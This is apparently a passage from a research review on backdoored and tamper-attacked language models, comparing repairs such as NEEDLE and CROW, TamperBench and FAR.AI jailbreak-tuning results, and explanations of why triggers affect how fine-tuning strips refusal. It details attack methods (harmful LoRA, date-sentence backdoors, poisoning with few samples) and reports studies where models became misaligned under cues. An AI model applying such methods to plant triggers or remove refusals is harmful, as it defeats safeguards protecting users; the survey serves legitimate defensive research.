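Some repair methods try to work without knowing the trigger. As Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe it in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, BEEAR searches for small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt that produce unwanted responses. It then trains the model to respond safely despite those changes, which stand in for the unknown trigger. Kim and colleagues note that repairs that don't need the trigger vary in success between models and attacks. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger, which the defender can use in a targeted repair.

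### Removing a trigger once it is known

Kim and colleagues developed NEEDLE for defenders who have already found the trigger. It edits the weights directly, without further training. They compared it with several other repairs on six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. None of the repairs removed the backdoored refusal behavior.

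The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after each repair and how much the repair changed the share of harmful responses to a separate set of harmful prompts. CROW and BD-VAX are fine-tuning methods that don't need the trigger.

| Repair | Backdoor still works, Gemma (%) | Backdoor still works, Qwen (%) | Change in harmful responses, Gemma (points) | Change in harmful responses, Qwen (points) |
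|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | 69.3 | 65.4 | +1.4 | −2.4 |
| The same data with the trigger inserted | 29.4 | 29.6 | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 | 63.3 | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 | 27.8 | +6.5 | +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 | 5.0 | +4.0 | −3.7 |

Results varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted into ordinary prompts cut the success rate of the insult and false-refusal backdoors to 1 percent or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84 to 92 percent of the time. The training data consisted of general instructions, so the model probably saw too few coding requests to learn that the trigger should have no effect on them. NEEDLE's apparent safety improvement on Qwen also comes almost entirely from one backdoored model, whose harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. In the other five,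 harmful responses rose by about 1 point on average.

CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, but it also raised the rate of harmful responses to test prompts without a trigger by about 20 percentage points. A backdoored model therefore needs another ordinary safety test after repair.

NEEDLE tries to avoid this side effect. It first averages the model's activations for triggered and untriggered prompts, and the difference between the averages gives a backdoor direction $b$. It then finds four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. Removing $b$ from the weights outright can damage refusal because the directions overlap. NEEDLE therefore makes its edit along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions:

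$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

After the edit, $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction. The edit doesn't change the matrix's contribution to refusal, because $u$ is orthogonal to the refusal directions and therefore $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the horizontal axis represent refusal, let $b=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and let one column of the weight matrix be $(1,\,1)$. Removing $b$ in the ordinary way changes the column to $(-0.12,\,0.16)$, so its refusal component falls from 1 to $-0.12$. NEEDLE changes the column to $(1,\,-1.33)$, which keeps the refusal component at 1 and removes the component along $b$, since $0.8\times1-0.6\times1.33\approx0$.

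NEEDLE edits the layers one at a time and adds a small correction at each, because changes in earlier layers can still disturb refusal in later ones. In one backdoored Gemma model, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8.

The edit also has to change the part of the network that controls the behaviour. Khilar's weight-only method recovers triggers well but can't be used to choose what to repair. The backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after every weight the method had read was restored to its original value. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reported a similar problem in models that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but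 did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features, which carried the signal between layers, did suppress the switch.

A backdoor that removes refusal would be a difficult case for NEEDLE. The trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, so the backdoor direction may lie largely within the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects. In the two-dimensional example, this overlap would shrink $u$ and require a larger edit. If the overlap were complete, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible. The backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests give some support to this concern, because they also overlap with refusal and were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. After the edit, they still worked up to 6.5 percent of the time on Gemma and 15.5 percent on Qwen.

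For a refusal backdoor, a defender who knows the trigger can take the more direct approach of training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. The failure on code backdoors suggests that inserting the trigger into harmless prompts would not be enough, because the training has to pair the trigger with the kind of request where the backdoor acts. The training would also need to cover variants of the trigger, since backdoors often respond to words and fragments the attacker never chose.

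## Direct comparisons of how far each style weakens refusal

For someone who alters a model for private use, a trigger is useful only if it makes the attack stronger. The broadest evidence comes from TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. An earlier study by Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI found that adding text to the harmful examples helped more, but mostly on closed models.

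### The TamperBench ranking

An attack can look weak because researchers chose poor training settings for it. To reduce this problem, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. They used a search program to choose the settings for each trial, using earlier results to aim for a higher StrongREJECT score. They reported the most harmful trial in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than one-tenth.

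Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and of these, only the multilingual attack also uses other data. The table gives their mean scores across the models.

| Attack | Text added to the harmful requests | Weights trained | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with jailbreak text | An argument for answering | LoRA | 0.84 |
| Full harmful fine-tuning | None | All | 0.82 |
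| Harmful LoRA | None | LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | A sentence about the date | LoRA | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | None, but the examples are in French | All | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | A request for ordinary, neutral answers | LoRA | 0.76 |

Comparing the backdoor with harmful LoRA is the fairest test of a trigger here, because both attacks use the same collection of harmful examples and the same type of fine-tuning. Harmful LoRA, which has no trigger, scored 0.02 higher. On the 313 prompts of the full StrongREJECT set, that gap would equal about six perfect answers. Hossain and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and picking the best of up to 40 trials tends to favour lucky runs, so it is safest to treat the two attacks as equally strong.

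The attack using jailbreak text also leads by a small margin, but more consistently. It had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, whereas six equally strong attacks would each come top on three or four. However, the 21 models are not independent tests, because five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences against tampering, and the other 16 are eight pairs of a base model (pretrained only) and its post-trained counterpart.

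The averages are also harder to interpret because they include eight base models. Before any attack, the researchers read ten responses from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and found no refusals. In nine of them, the model only continued the user's text without answering it. After harmful LoRA training, it answered eight of the ten requests. The model had little refusal to lose, so its score would have risen because it learned to answer questions. A high score after an attack is therefore weaker evidence of lost refusal for the base models than for a model like Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

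### How much of the score is refusal

A gap of a few hundredths between two attacks could come from refusals or from the quality of the answers. Across the malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the judge counted 10 percent of responses as refusals and gave average ratings of 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula gives approximately

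$$(1-0.10)\times\frac{0.955+0.938}{2}\approx 0.85$$

which matches the average score that Hossain and colleagues report for the model. Of the 0.15 that separates it from a perfect score, about 0.10 comes from the remaining refusals and 0.05 from imperfect answers. No attack could improve on this average by more than 0.15, however well it removed refusal.

Small models show the effect of answer quality more clearly. After malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 on average and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84, yet they refused almost equally often, at 12 and 10 percent. The smaller model's score was lower mostly because its answers were worse, so the lower score is not a sign of tamper resistance.

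The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters all had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks, and the strongest attack on each scored between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker with enough trials to find the strongest attack on one of these models would gain only a few hundredths over an average attack.

### Whether the trigger was present in the test

The backdoor's score of 0.79 probably measures compliance when the trigger is present. Hossain and colleagues describe how they add the trigger to the training prompts, but they don't say whether they also add it to the test prompts. However, they took the attack from Murphy and colleagues, who use the added text in both training and testing.

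If the test prompts lacked the trigger, 0.79 would measure compliance without it, and the model would refuse so rarely that the attack would effectively be trigger-free. This could happen because the training data contained no refusals. Whether or not the test prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor did no better than plain harmful data.

The date sentence is also not quite a meaningless trigger, because in TamperBench's version of the attack the training answers begin with a fixed statement that commits the model to answering in full. Training on this opening could weaken refusal whatever the prompt contains. A cleaner test would add the date sentence to the prompts without changing the answers. Murphy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-4.

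### Benign data and larger models

Benign fine-tuning weakened refusal much less than malicious fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.35 after full and LoRA fine-tuning on passages from books, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. One defended version of the model scored 0.26 after the benign attacks.

Even 0.35 probably overstates the harm that benign fine-tuning usually causes by accident. The researchers searched for the benign training run that made the model most harmful within the limit on lost ability, but an ordinary developer chooses settings that make the model do its job well and has no reason to end up with that run.

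The tests on larger models covered only two of the attacks.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with jailbreak text | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that larger models are about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives, and the scores support this. They ran 30 trials on each larger model instead of 40, and harmful LoRA used a different and much smaller set of harmful examples, which, if anything, should have weakened the attack. On Qwen3, the jailbreak text's lead over harmful LoRA shrank from 0.08 at 8 billion parameters to 0.02 at 32 billion, although the change of data makes that comparison loose. They did not test the backdoor on the larger models, so TamperBench provides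 no evidence of what a meaningless trigger would add at that scale.

### FAR.AI's jailbreak-tuning study

Much of the evidence that a trigger makes an attack stronger comes from a 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues. They attacked closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through commercial fine-tuning services, and ran a smaller set of experiments on two open-weight models. OpenAI and Amazon, whose service they used for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data, but this did not prevent jailbreak-tuning. Google's service had no such screening. In the main experiments, a small minority of the training examples were harmful.

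The researchers scored each model on 60 StrongREJECT prompts. They compared a jailbreak-tuned model, tested with its added text, to a model tuned on plain harmful data, which needs no added text. This is the right comparison for an attacker who knows the text and can always include it.

On GPT-4o, plain harmful data gave a score of about 0.35, and style instructions gave 0.7 or more. Meaningless triggers also raised the scores of some models. Jailbreak text gave the highest score on every model according to the paper's text, or on "nearly every model" according to a figure caption. Its scores were generally 0.8 or above.

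Unlike the TamperBench results, these come with 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals allow for the fact that every attack faced the same 60 prompts, some of which are easier than others. As a rough guide to their size, suppose the scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.4. The margin of error on the average is then

$$1.96\times\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 0.10$$

An increase from 0.35 to 0.7 is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. A test of this size would not detect a gap of 0.02, like the one between the backdoor and harmful LoRA in TamperBench.

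Murphy and colleagues also calculated rank intervals, the range of places each attack could plausibly hold in the ranking. Jailbreak text ranked first with 95 percent confidence on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and in the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. There is no result for plain harmful data on Claude 3 Haiku, so the rankings don't show whether adding the text helped on that model.

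The stronger attacks generally left the models' other abilities intact. Three of the four OpenAI models tested scored about as well on 570 multiple-choice MMLU questions after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse after every kind of fine-tuning, including on plain harmful data. The higher harmfulness scores are therefore unlikely to come from a general breakdown that made the models answer anything.

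### The separate test on GPT-4

The GPT-4 experiment is small, but it comes closest to isolating the effect of a meaningless trigger. Murphy and colleagues used a simpler version of the date backdoor that only adds the date sentence to the user's request. The table gives the lowest and highest results from three points late in training.

| Harmful training data | Test requests refused (percent) | StrongREJECT score |
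|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88–95 | 0.03–0.06 |
| With a date sentence | 68–69 | 0.22–0.25 |
| With jailbreak text | 41–52 | 0.36–0.45 |
| With a neutral style instruction | 26–39 | 0.46–0.55 |

Adding a sentence unrelated to safety cut refusals by about 20 percentage points or more. The style instruction reduced refusals even more than the jailbreak text, which is odd because it asks for unremarkable answers and doesn't argue for answering harmful requests. In TamperBench, the same kind of instruction tied for the lowest score of the six harmful attacks.

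The researchers chose these conditions because they involved so little harmful data that plain fine-tuning left most refusal in place. This makes differences between attacks easy to see, but it also means the experiment compares the additions where plain harmful data weaken refusal least. An attacker with the weights can train on as much harmful data as they like, and the date sentence's fourfold or greater advantage wouldn't carry over to an attack that already scores 0.8.

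The researchers also used GPT-4 to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. Unlike the main experiments, this one tested a jailbreak-tuned model on plain requests, without the jailbreak text, and found it only slightly more harmful than before tuning. A model trained on plain harmful data became more harmful when the researchers added the jailbreak text to its test prompts, though less so than a model that had also trained with that text. On GPT-4, at least, the jailbreak text worked as a trigger, and without it the model kept most of its refusal behavior.

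That result is for one closed model whose training data were mostly harmless, so it doesn't establish that a model trained only on harmful examples with added text would also keep refusing harmful requests without that text. Such a model could more easily learn to comply with everything, because its training would be much more one-sided.

### The same attacks on open weights

Murphy and colleagues repeated part of the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These experiments are the closest to TamperBench's setting. They varied the amount of harmful data, the size of the training steps and the length of training, and compared five kinds of data: plain harmful data, the date backdoor, two jailbreak texts and purely benign data.

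Every attack had little effect when training was very light, and every harmful attack had close to the maximum effect when training was heavy. Between these extremes, the two jailbreak texts weakened refusal clearly more than the date backdoor and plain harmful data, neither of which was consistently stronger than the other. Benign data alone had a limited effect at every level of training.

The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their finding that backdoors can make an attack more severe. They suggest that the benefit of a backdoor may depend on how strong the model is, but say they don't fully understand when or why it appears.

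### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. In both, jailbreak text ranks first in most comparisons, and a date sentence has no consistent benefit on open-weight models. The difference that needs explaining is that adding text had a large effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4 but a small one in TamperBench.

One reason is that TamperBench's harmful LoRA and jailbreak-tuning attacks trained only on harmful examples, and used many more of them than FAR.AI's main experiments did. Murphy and colleagues compared their usual mixture with entirely harmful data on two Google models. The entirely harmful data raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 0.5, though the amount depended on the added text, and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.1 to 0.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had less room to rise because they were already high.

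The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data a hundredfold made little difference to triggered compliance, which depended mainly on how many harmful examples the model saw. The researchers did not test whether this also holds for harmful data without a trigger. If it does, TamperBench's attacks were strong mostly because they used more harmful examples, and less because they removed the harmless ones.

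TamperBench's search over training settings would also narrow the gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack works well under half of all settings and another works well under a tenth of them. In a single trial, the first is five times as likely to succeed. Over 40 independent trials, the chance that the less reliable attack succeeds at least once is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{40}\approx 0.985$$

so a benchmark that keeps the best trial would find the two almost equal. Murphy and colleagues make a related point when they say that jailbreak text should help most when an attacker has little data, little computing power or few chances to try different settings. An attack can therefore be easier to carry out without having a higher maximum effect.

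The maximum score limits how much difference between attacks the scores can show. Plain harmful data left GPT-4o at about 0.35, so adding text could raise the score by up to 0.65. In TamperBench, harmful LoRA already averaged 0.81, which left much less room for an increase. Two attacks that remove refusal at very different speeds can end up with nearly the same score once both have removed most of it.

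None of this fully explains the result for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Murphy and colleagues trained it entirely on harmful data, and a trigger made of random words still removed more refusal than plain harmful data did. A shortage of harmful examples can't explain that difference, so the model itself probably matters too. The closed models in the study are presumably larger than most of those in TamperBench and had different safety training, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

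### Jailbreak text and meaningless triggers

Results for jailbreak text are poor evidence about triggers in general, because the text itself encourages compliance. Murphy and colleagues found that texts that worked better as prompts on the original models also tended to produce stronger attacks when used in fine-tuning. They had few data points, particularly for texts that worked well as prompts alone, but the correlation held when they left out the texts that scored zero.

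Fine-tuning still contributed most of the effect. The researchers also tested several published jailbreak methods as prompts on untuned models. None scored as high as 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the other models, well below jailbreak-tuning with jailbreak text. One of these methods is designed to make many attempts at each request but was tested with only one, so it may score higher in normal use.

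The useful comparisons for a meaningless trigger are between models that started out the same and differ in whether the harmful examples contained the trigger. The table lists these comparisons, including two experiments by Qi and colleagues described earlier. Decimals are StrongREJECT scores and percentages are harmfulness rates.

| Model | Weights | Plain harmful data | Trigger-based, with trigger | Source |
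|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 0.03–0.06 | 0.22–0.25 | Murphy and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | Lower | Higher | Murphy and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 91.8% | 63.3% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Open | 88.9% | 90.9% | Qi, Panda and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Open | Order varies | Order varies | Murphy and colleagues |
| Mean of TamperBench's models | Open | 0.81 | 0.79 (trigger probably present) | Hossain and colleagues |

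On open-weight models, fine-tuning with a meaningless trigger has weakened refusal slightly more than trigger-free fine-tuning in some comparisons and slightly less in others. On closed models the differences are larger but also go in both directions. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor attack weakened refusal much less than the trigger-free attack, possibly because the backdoor's training data also included refusals. An attacker who has the weights and plenty of harmful data has little reason to expect a meaningless trigger to help.

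All the trigger-based results in the table are for requests that carry the trigger. Without it, a well-made backdoor leaves most refusal in place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger across a wide range of dataset sizes, with five training runs for each combination of data. It also refused when given a similar-looking but incorrect trigger, unlike some of the backdoors in Microsoft's tests, which responded to fragments of the trigger. The experiment had no trigger-free model for comparison, so it shows that a backdoored model can keep its refusals but not whether the trigger made the attack stronger.

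The earlier results for Llama-2-7B-Chat showed that a backdoor can match a trigger-free attack when the trigger is present and still produce few harmful responses to requests without it. Such a backdoor would be of little use to someone who wants to publish a model that answers anyone's harmful requests, unless they also published the trigger.

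## Why a trigger may strengthen or weaken an attack

Nobody has fully explained why adding text to harmful examples made attacks much stronger on GPT-4o and GPT-4 but often made little difference on open-weight models. Murphy and colleagues, who measured the largest effects, say they have no complete answer. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

### Refusal may depend on the first few tokens

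Safety training may work mainly by making a refusal the most likely start to a model's answer to a harmful request. If so, an attack only has to change the first few tokens, and a trigger that controls those tokens also controls the rest of the answer.

Most of the evidence comes from the 2024 study *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. They also made base models, which have no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma-7B. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could work just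 by making models more likely to begin one.

When researchers started a safety-trained Llama model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful response 42.1 percent of the time. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at the first few token positions, and six updates raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

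*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason for this pattern. Once an answer begins as a refusal, the model can easily predict the rest, so it learns little from the later tokens. The paper also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, which would make the first-token explanation incomplete.

Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the opening. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the model being trained gives to target token $t$, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Their constrained objective minimises

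$$\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1+\rho_t^{-\beta_t}\right)$$

averaged over the training examples. Its gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $\rho_t=1$, so $w_t=1$ and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, then $\rho_t=100$. With $\beta_t=2$ the weight falls to 0.0002, so the token has almost no further effect on training. With $\beta_t=0.1$ the weight is still 0.77. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which protects the first five tokens and leaves later ones fairly free to change.

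The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after constrained fine-tuning.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Ordinary | Constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT: before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Implicitly harmful | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, trigger absent | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
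| Backdoor, trigger present | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

Constraining the opening tokens blocked most of the effect of every attack, which suggests that trigger-based and trigger-free attacks both work largely through the first few tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor attack scored higher than openly harmful data by 2.0 points on Llama and 0.7 on Gemma, differences too small to distinguish from variation between runs. This fits the first-token explanation, since two attacks that work through the same tokens could be equally strong, with no obvious reason for a trigger to help.

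The constrained runs also started with smaller updates, which accounts for some of the protection. On Llama, the smaller initial updates alone cut harmful responses after implicitly harmful training from 79.5 to 44.8 percent. They had much less effect on the backdoor, which still produced harmful responses 80.5 percent of the time with the trigger. With the constraint but without the smaller initial updates, that rate was 9.7 percent, so the evidence that the opening of the response matters is particularly good for the backdoor.

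Another experiment in the same study is harder to reconcile with the first-token explanation. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training in which it had to return to a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, then repeated the attacks with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Harmful responses after the attack (percent) | Standard Llama-2-7B-Chat | With deeper safety training |
|---|---|---|
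| Openly harmful data | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Backdoor, trigger absent | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9 | 80.0 |

The extra training weakened the trigger-free attack much more than the backdoor. On the retrained model the backdoor was ahead by 25 points, and by 32 when the attacks started with smaller updates. If both attacks only changed the opening, deeper safety training should have weakened them about equally. One possible reason it didn't is that none of the extra safety examples contained the trigger, so a model could learn to comply with triggered requests without contradicting those examples.

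This advantage for a meaningless trigger is larger than in any of the open-weight comparisons in the previous section. However, it was measured on one model, and the study does not report how much it varied between runs. The backdoor dataset was also larger because it included refusals, so the model may have received more updates.

The first-token explanation could account for part of the effect of added text in Murphy and colleagues' study. The training answers paired with the added text often began with the same fixed, compliant opening, which a model can learn quickly. But the date sentence reduced GPT-4's refusals even without such an opening, so the opening can't explain the whole effect.

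Results from Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1 also may not describe current models well. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the alignment of current models shallow, but cites the 2024 study for this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews work that instead locates refusal in a small part of the network, such as 50 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in Llama models. Both descriptions could be right, since a few components might determine how an answer begins.

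### A trigger may show the model when to comply

Harmful data without a trigger train a model to stop refusing harmful requests in general. With a trigger, the model can learn to comply only when the trigger is present, which may take less training because its usual behaviour can stay mostly the same.

A very simple model shows how this could make an attack faster. Let $p$ be the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, and suppose that

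$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-4+u+vs$$

where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Both $u$ and $v$ start at zero, so the model initially complies with about 2 percent of requests. Raising $u$ increases compliance with every harmful request, while raising $v$ increases it only when the trigger is present. Plain harmful examples can raise only $u$. Each triggered example raises $u$ and $v$ together, so it has about twice the effect on triggered requests.

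The figures below come from taking small gradient steps in this equation, not from an experiment. They are compliance percentages after a short training run and after one eight times as long.

| Training data | Short run: trigger present | Short run: trigger absent | Long run: trigger present | Long run: trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no trigger | 16 | 16 | 93 | 93 |
| Harmful answers with the trigger | 50 | 12 | 97 | 44 |
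| The same, plus refusals without the trigger | 47 | 11 | 92 | 11 |

The trigger triples compliance after the short run but adds only four points after the long one, which resembles the pattern in FAR.AI's and TamperBench's results. The equation predicts that a trigger always helps at least slightly when the training data contain no refusals, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the date trigger sometimes did worse than plain harmful data. The equation also assumes that the trigger is as easy to learn from as the request, which may be false for an arbitrary phrase.

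To support the idea that triggers strengthen an attack, Murphy and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. According to Murphy and colleagues, this emergent misalignment was far greater when the models had a backdoor. Writing insecure code is not a test of refusal, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks on refusal.

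Later experiments with contextual triggers are mixed. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open-weight models on bad medical advice that always came with a formatting instruction. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions at these rates:

| Misaligned answers (percent) | Instruction absent | Instruction present |
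|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 |

Saxena gives a baseline of 9.5 to 23.5 percent, almost the same range as with the instruction present. The instruction therefore confined the misbehaviour without clearly making it stronger. The training data contained no good advice for contrast, so a model can apparently learn to tie a behaviour to a cue without examples of how to behave when the cue is absent. This makes it more plausible that FAR.AI's jailbreak-tuned models still refused some plain requests. The misbehaviour was less confined for financial advice, where Qwen gave misaligned answers 16 percent of the time without the instruction and 40 percent with it.

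Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report one case in which a cue increased the behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. These models claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. When the training examples also carried an instruction about role-play, models tested with that instruction made the claim nearly 100 percent of the time. When tested without it, seven of the ten models did so at most 1 percent of the time.

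That increase may be weak evidence about meaningless triggers, because the instruction to play an unexpected character directly encouraged the behaviour. The increase also hardly carried over to other questions, where the models gave misaligned answers 13 percent of the time with the instruction, compared with 11 percent for models trained without it. A different instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back.

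A cue can work without exactly matching the training text. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts that bring back a behaviour learned under a particular instruction. The most effective prompts put the model in internal states closest to those the original instruction produced, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity of wording did. The finding supports the idea that models learn when a behaviour applies, but the correlation doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

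### The added text may already weaken refusal

Some added text makes a model more likely to comply even before fine-tuning. In the equation above, such text might start the model at $-2$ instead of $-4$, so fine-tuning would have to raise the value by less.

The main evidence is the correlation that Murphy and colleagues found between a text's effect on the original model and its effect after fine-tuning. It is based on few data points, but it held when texts that scored zero on the original model were excluded. Excluding them matters because a text that almost works and a text that does nothing can both score zero.

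Answer quality could explain some of the correlation. Several of the added texts are instructions to answer in a cipher or a less widely used language, and the resulting answers scored lower than the models' refusal rates would suggest. Such texts would tend to produce low scores both before and after fine-tuning, even if they had no particular effect on refusal. Comparing refusal rates instead of StrongREJECT scores would help separate the effect of answer quality from that of refusal.

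Research on inoculation prompting found a related pattern. In this method, developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction asking for it, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not adopt it generally. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions which drew out more of the behaviour before training were usually better at confining it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This supports a link between a text's initial effect and what the model learns from it. But the experiments measured how little of the behaviour remained without the instruction, so they don't show that the behaviour becomes stronger when the instruction is present.

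A text's initial effect may explain why jailbreak text usually ranks first, but it is hard to explain the GPT-4 results this way, since the neutral style instruction worked better than the jailbreak text and even the date sentence helped. The gains from style instructions and meaningless triggers need another explanation.

### Training that preserves refusal may weaken the attack

None of the three explanations accounts for the possibility that making a backdoor stealthy weakens the attack. The refusals in contrastive training change the same weights as the harmful answers, so they may undo some of what the model learns from those answers.

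*On the Privacy of LLMs* suggests that a model can most easily fit both kinds of example by learning to comply whenever the trigger appears, regardless of the rest of the input. If the model learns this shortcut quickly, the refusals should weaken the attack only slightly. The paper bases this on reasoning about the training objective and doesn't measure the shortcut directly.

The refusals also have little effect at first, because the model already gives them a high probability. Their effect grows only as the model starts to comply without the trigger. In the simple equation, adding them lowers triggered compliance from 50 to 47 percent after the short run and from 97 to 92 percent after the long one. The reduction would be larger if the trigger were hard to detect, because $v$ would grow more slowly and the refusals would keep $u$ from compensating.

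The overlap Kim and colleagues found between backdoor and refusal directions could add to the difficulty of a trigger-based attack, because it may be hard to strengthen one direction while preserving the other.

Results on chat models are mixed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor attack was much weaker than fine-tuning on plain harmful data, even with the trigger present, as expected from this explanation. But contrastive training did not weaken the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, so preserving refusal doesn't always have this effect.

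Work on other behaviours suggests that examples without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which of their features should set off the behaviour. The clean examples make this clear because they share every feature except the trigger.

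Saxena found that adding good medical advice to the training data had almost no effect on the rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present, which went from 12.2–22.8 percent to 11.8–21.8 percent across the three models. The cue was conspicuous and there were far more harmful examples than a minimal attack would need, so there may have been little ambiguity for the good advice to remove.

In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, mixing benign conversations with insecure code generally reduced misalignment, even when the cue was present. On some questions, though, GPT-4o was most misaligned when the data contained an intermediate amount of insecure code.

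None of these three studies used refusals of harmful requests as the clean examples. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same triggered harmful answers, with and without added refusals, and measure how often each copy complies with triggered harmful requests after several lengths of training. If the copies trained with refusals complied less at first but later caught up, the refusals would be slowing the attack. If the gap remained after long training, the refusals would be limiting how strong the attack can become.

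## Whether tamper-resistant safeguards stop either style

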